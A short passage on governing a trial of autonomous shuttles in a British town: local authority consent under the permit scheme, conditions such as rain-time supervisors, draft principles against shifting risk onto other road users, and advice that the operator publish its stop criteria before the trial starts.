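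Local consent can address part of the objection. Under the British permit scheme, operators need the consent of the relevant local authorities or transport bodies, so people who answer to the town's residents can refuse or ask for conditions. They might ask for a supervisor on every journey in the rain, or for separate figures on children and wheelchair users. Under the draft principles, vehicles should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which would rule out a service that protects its passengers by shifting risk onto the shoppers.

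The town should also ask the operator to publish, before the trial starts, which results would keep the shuttles out of the rain. If the supervisor brakes after 29,000 hours without an event, a team that wants to launch has a strong incentive to decide that the supervisor acted too early.
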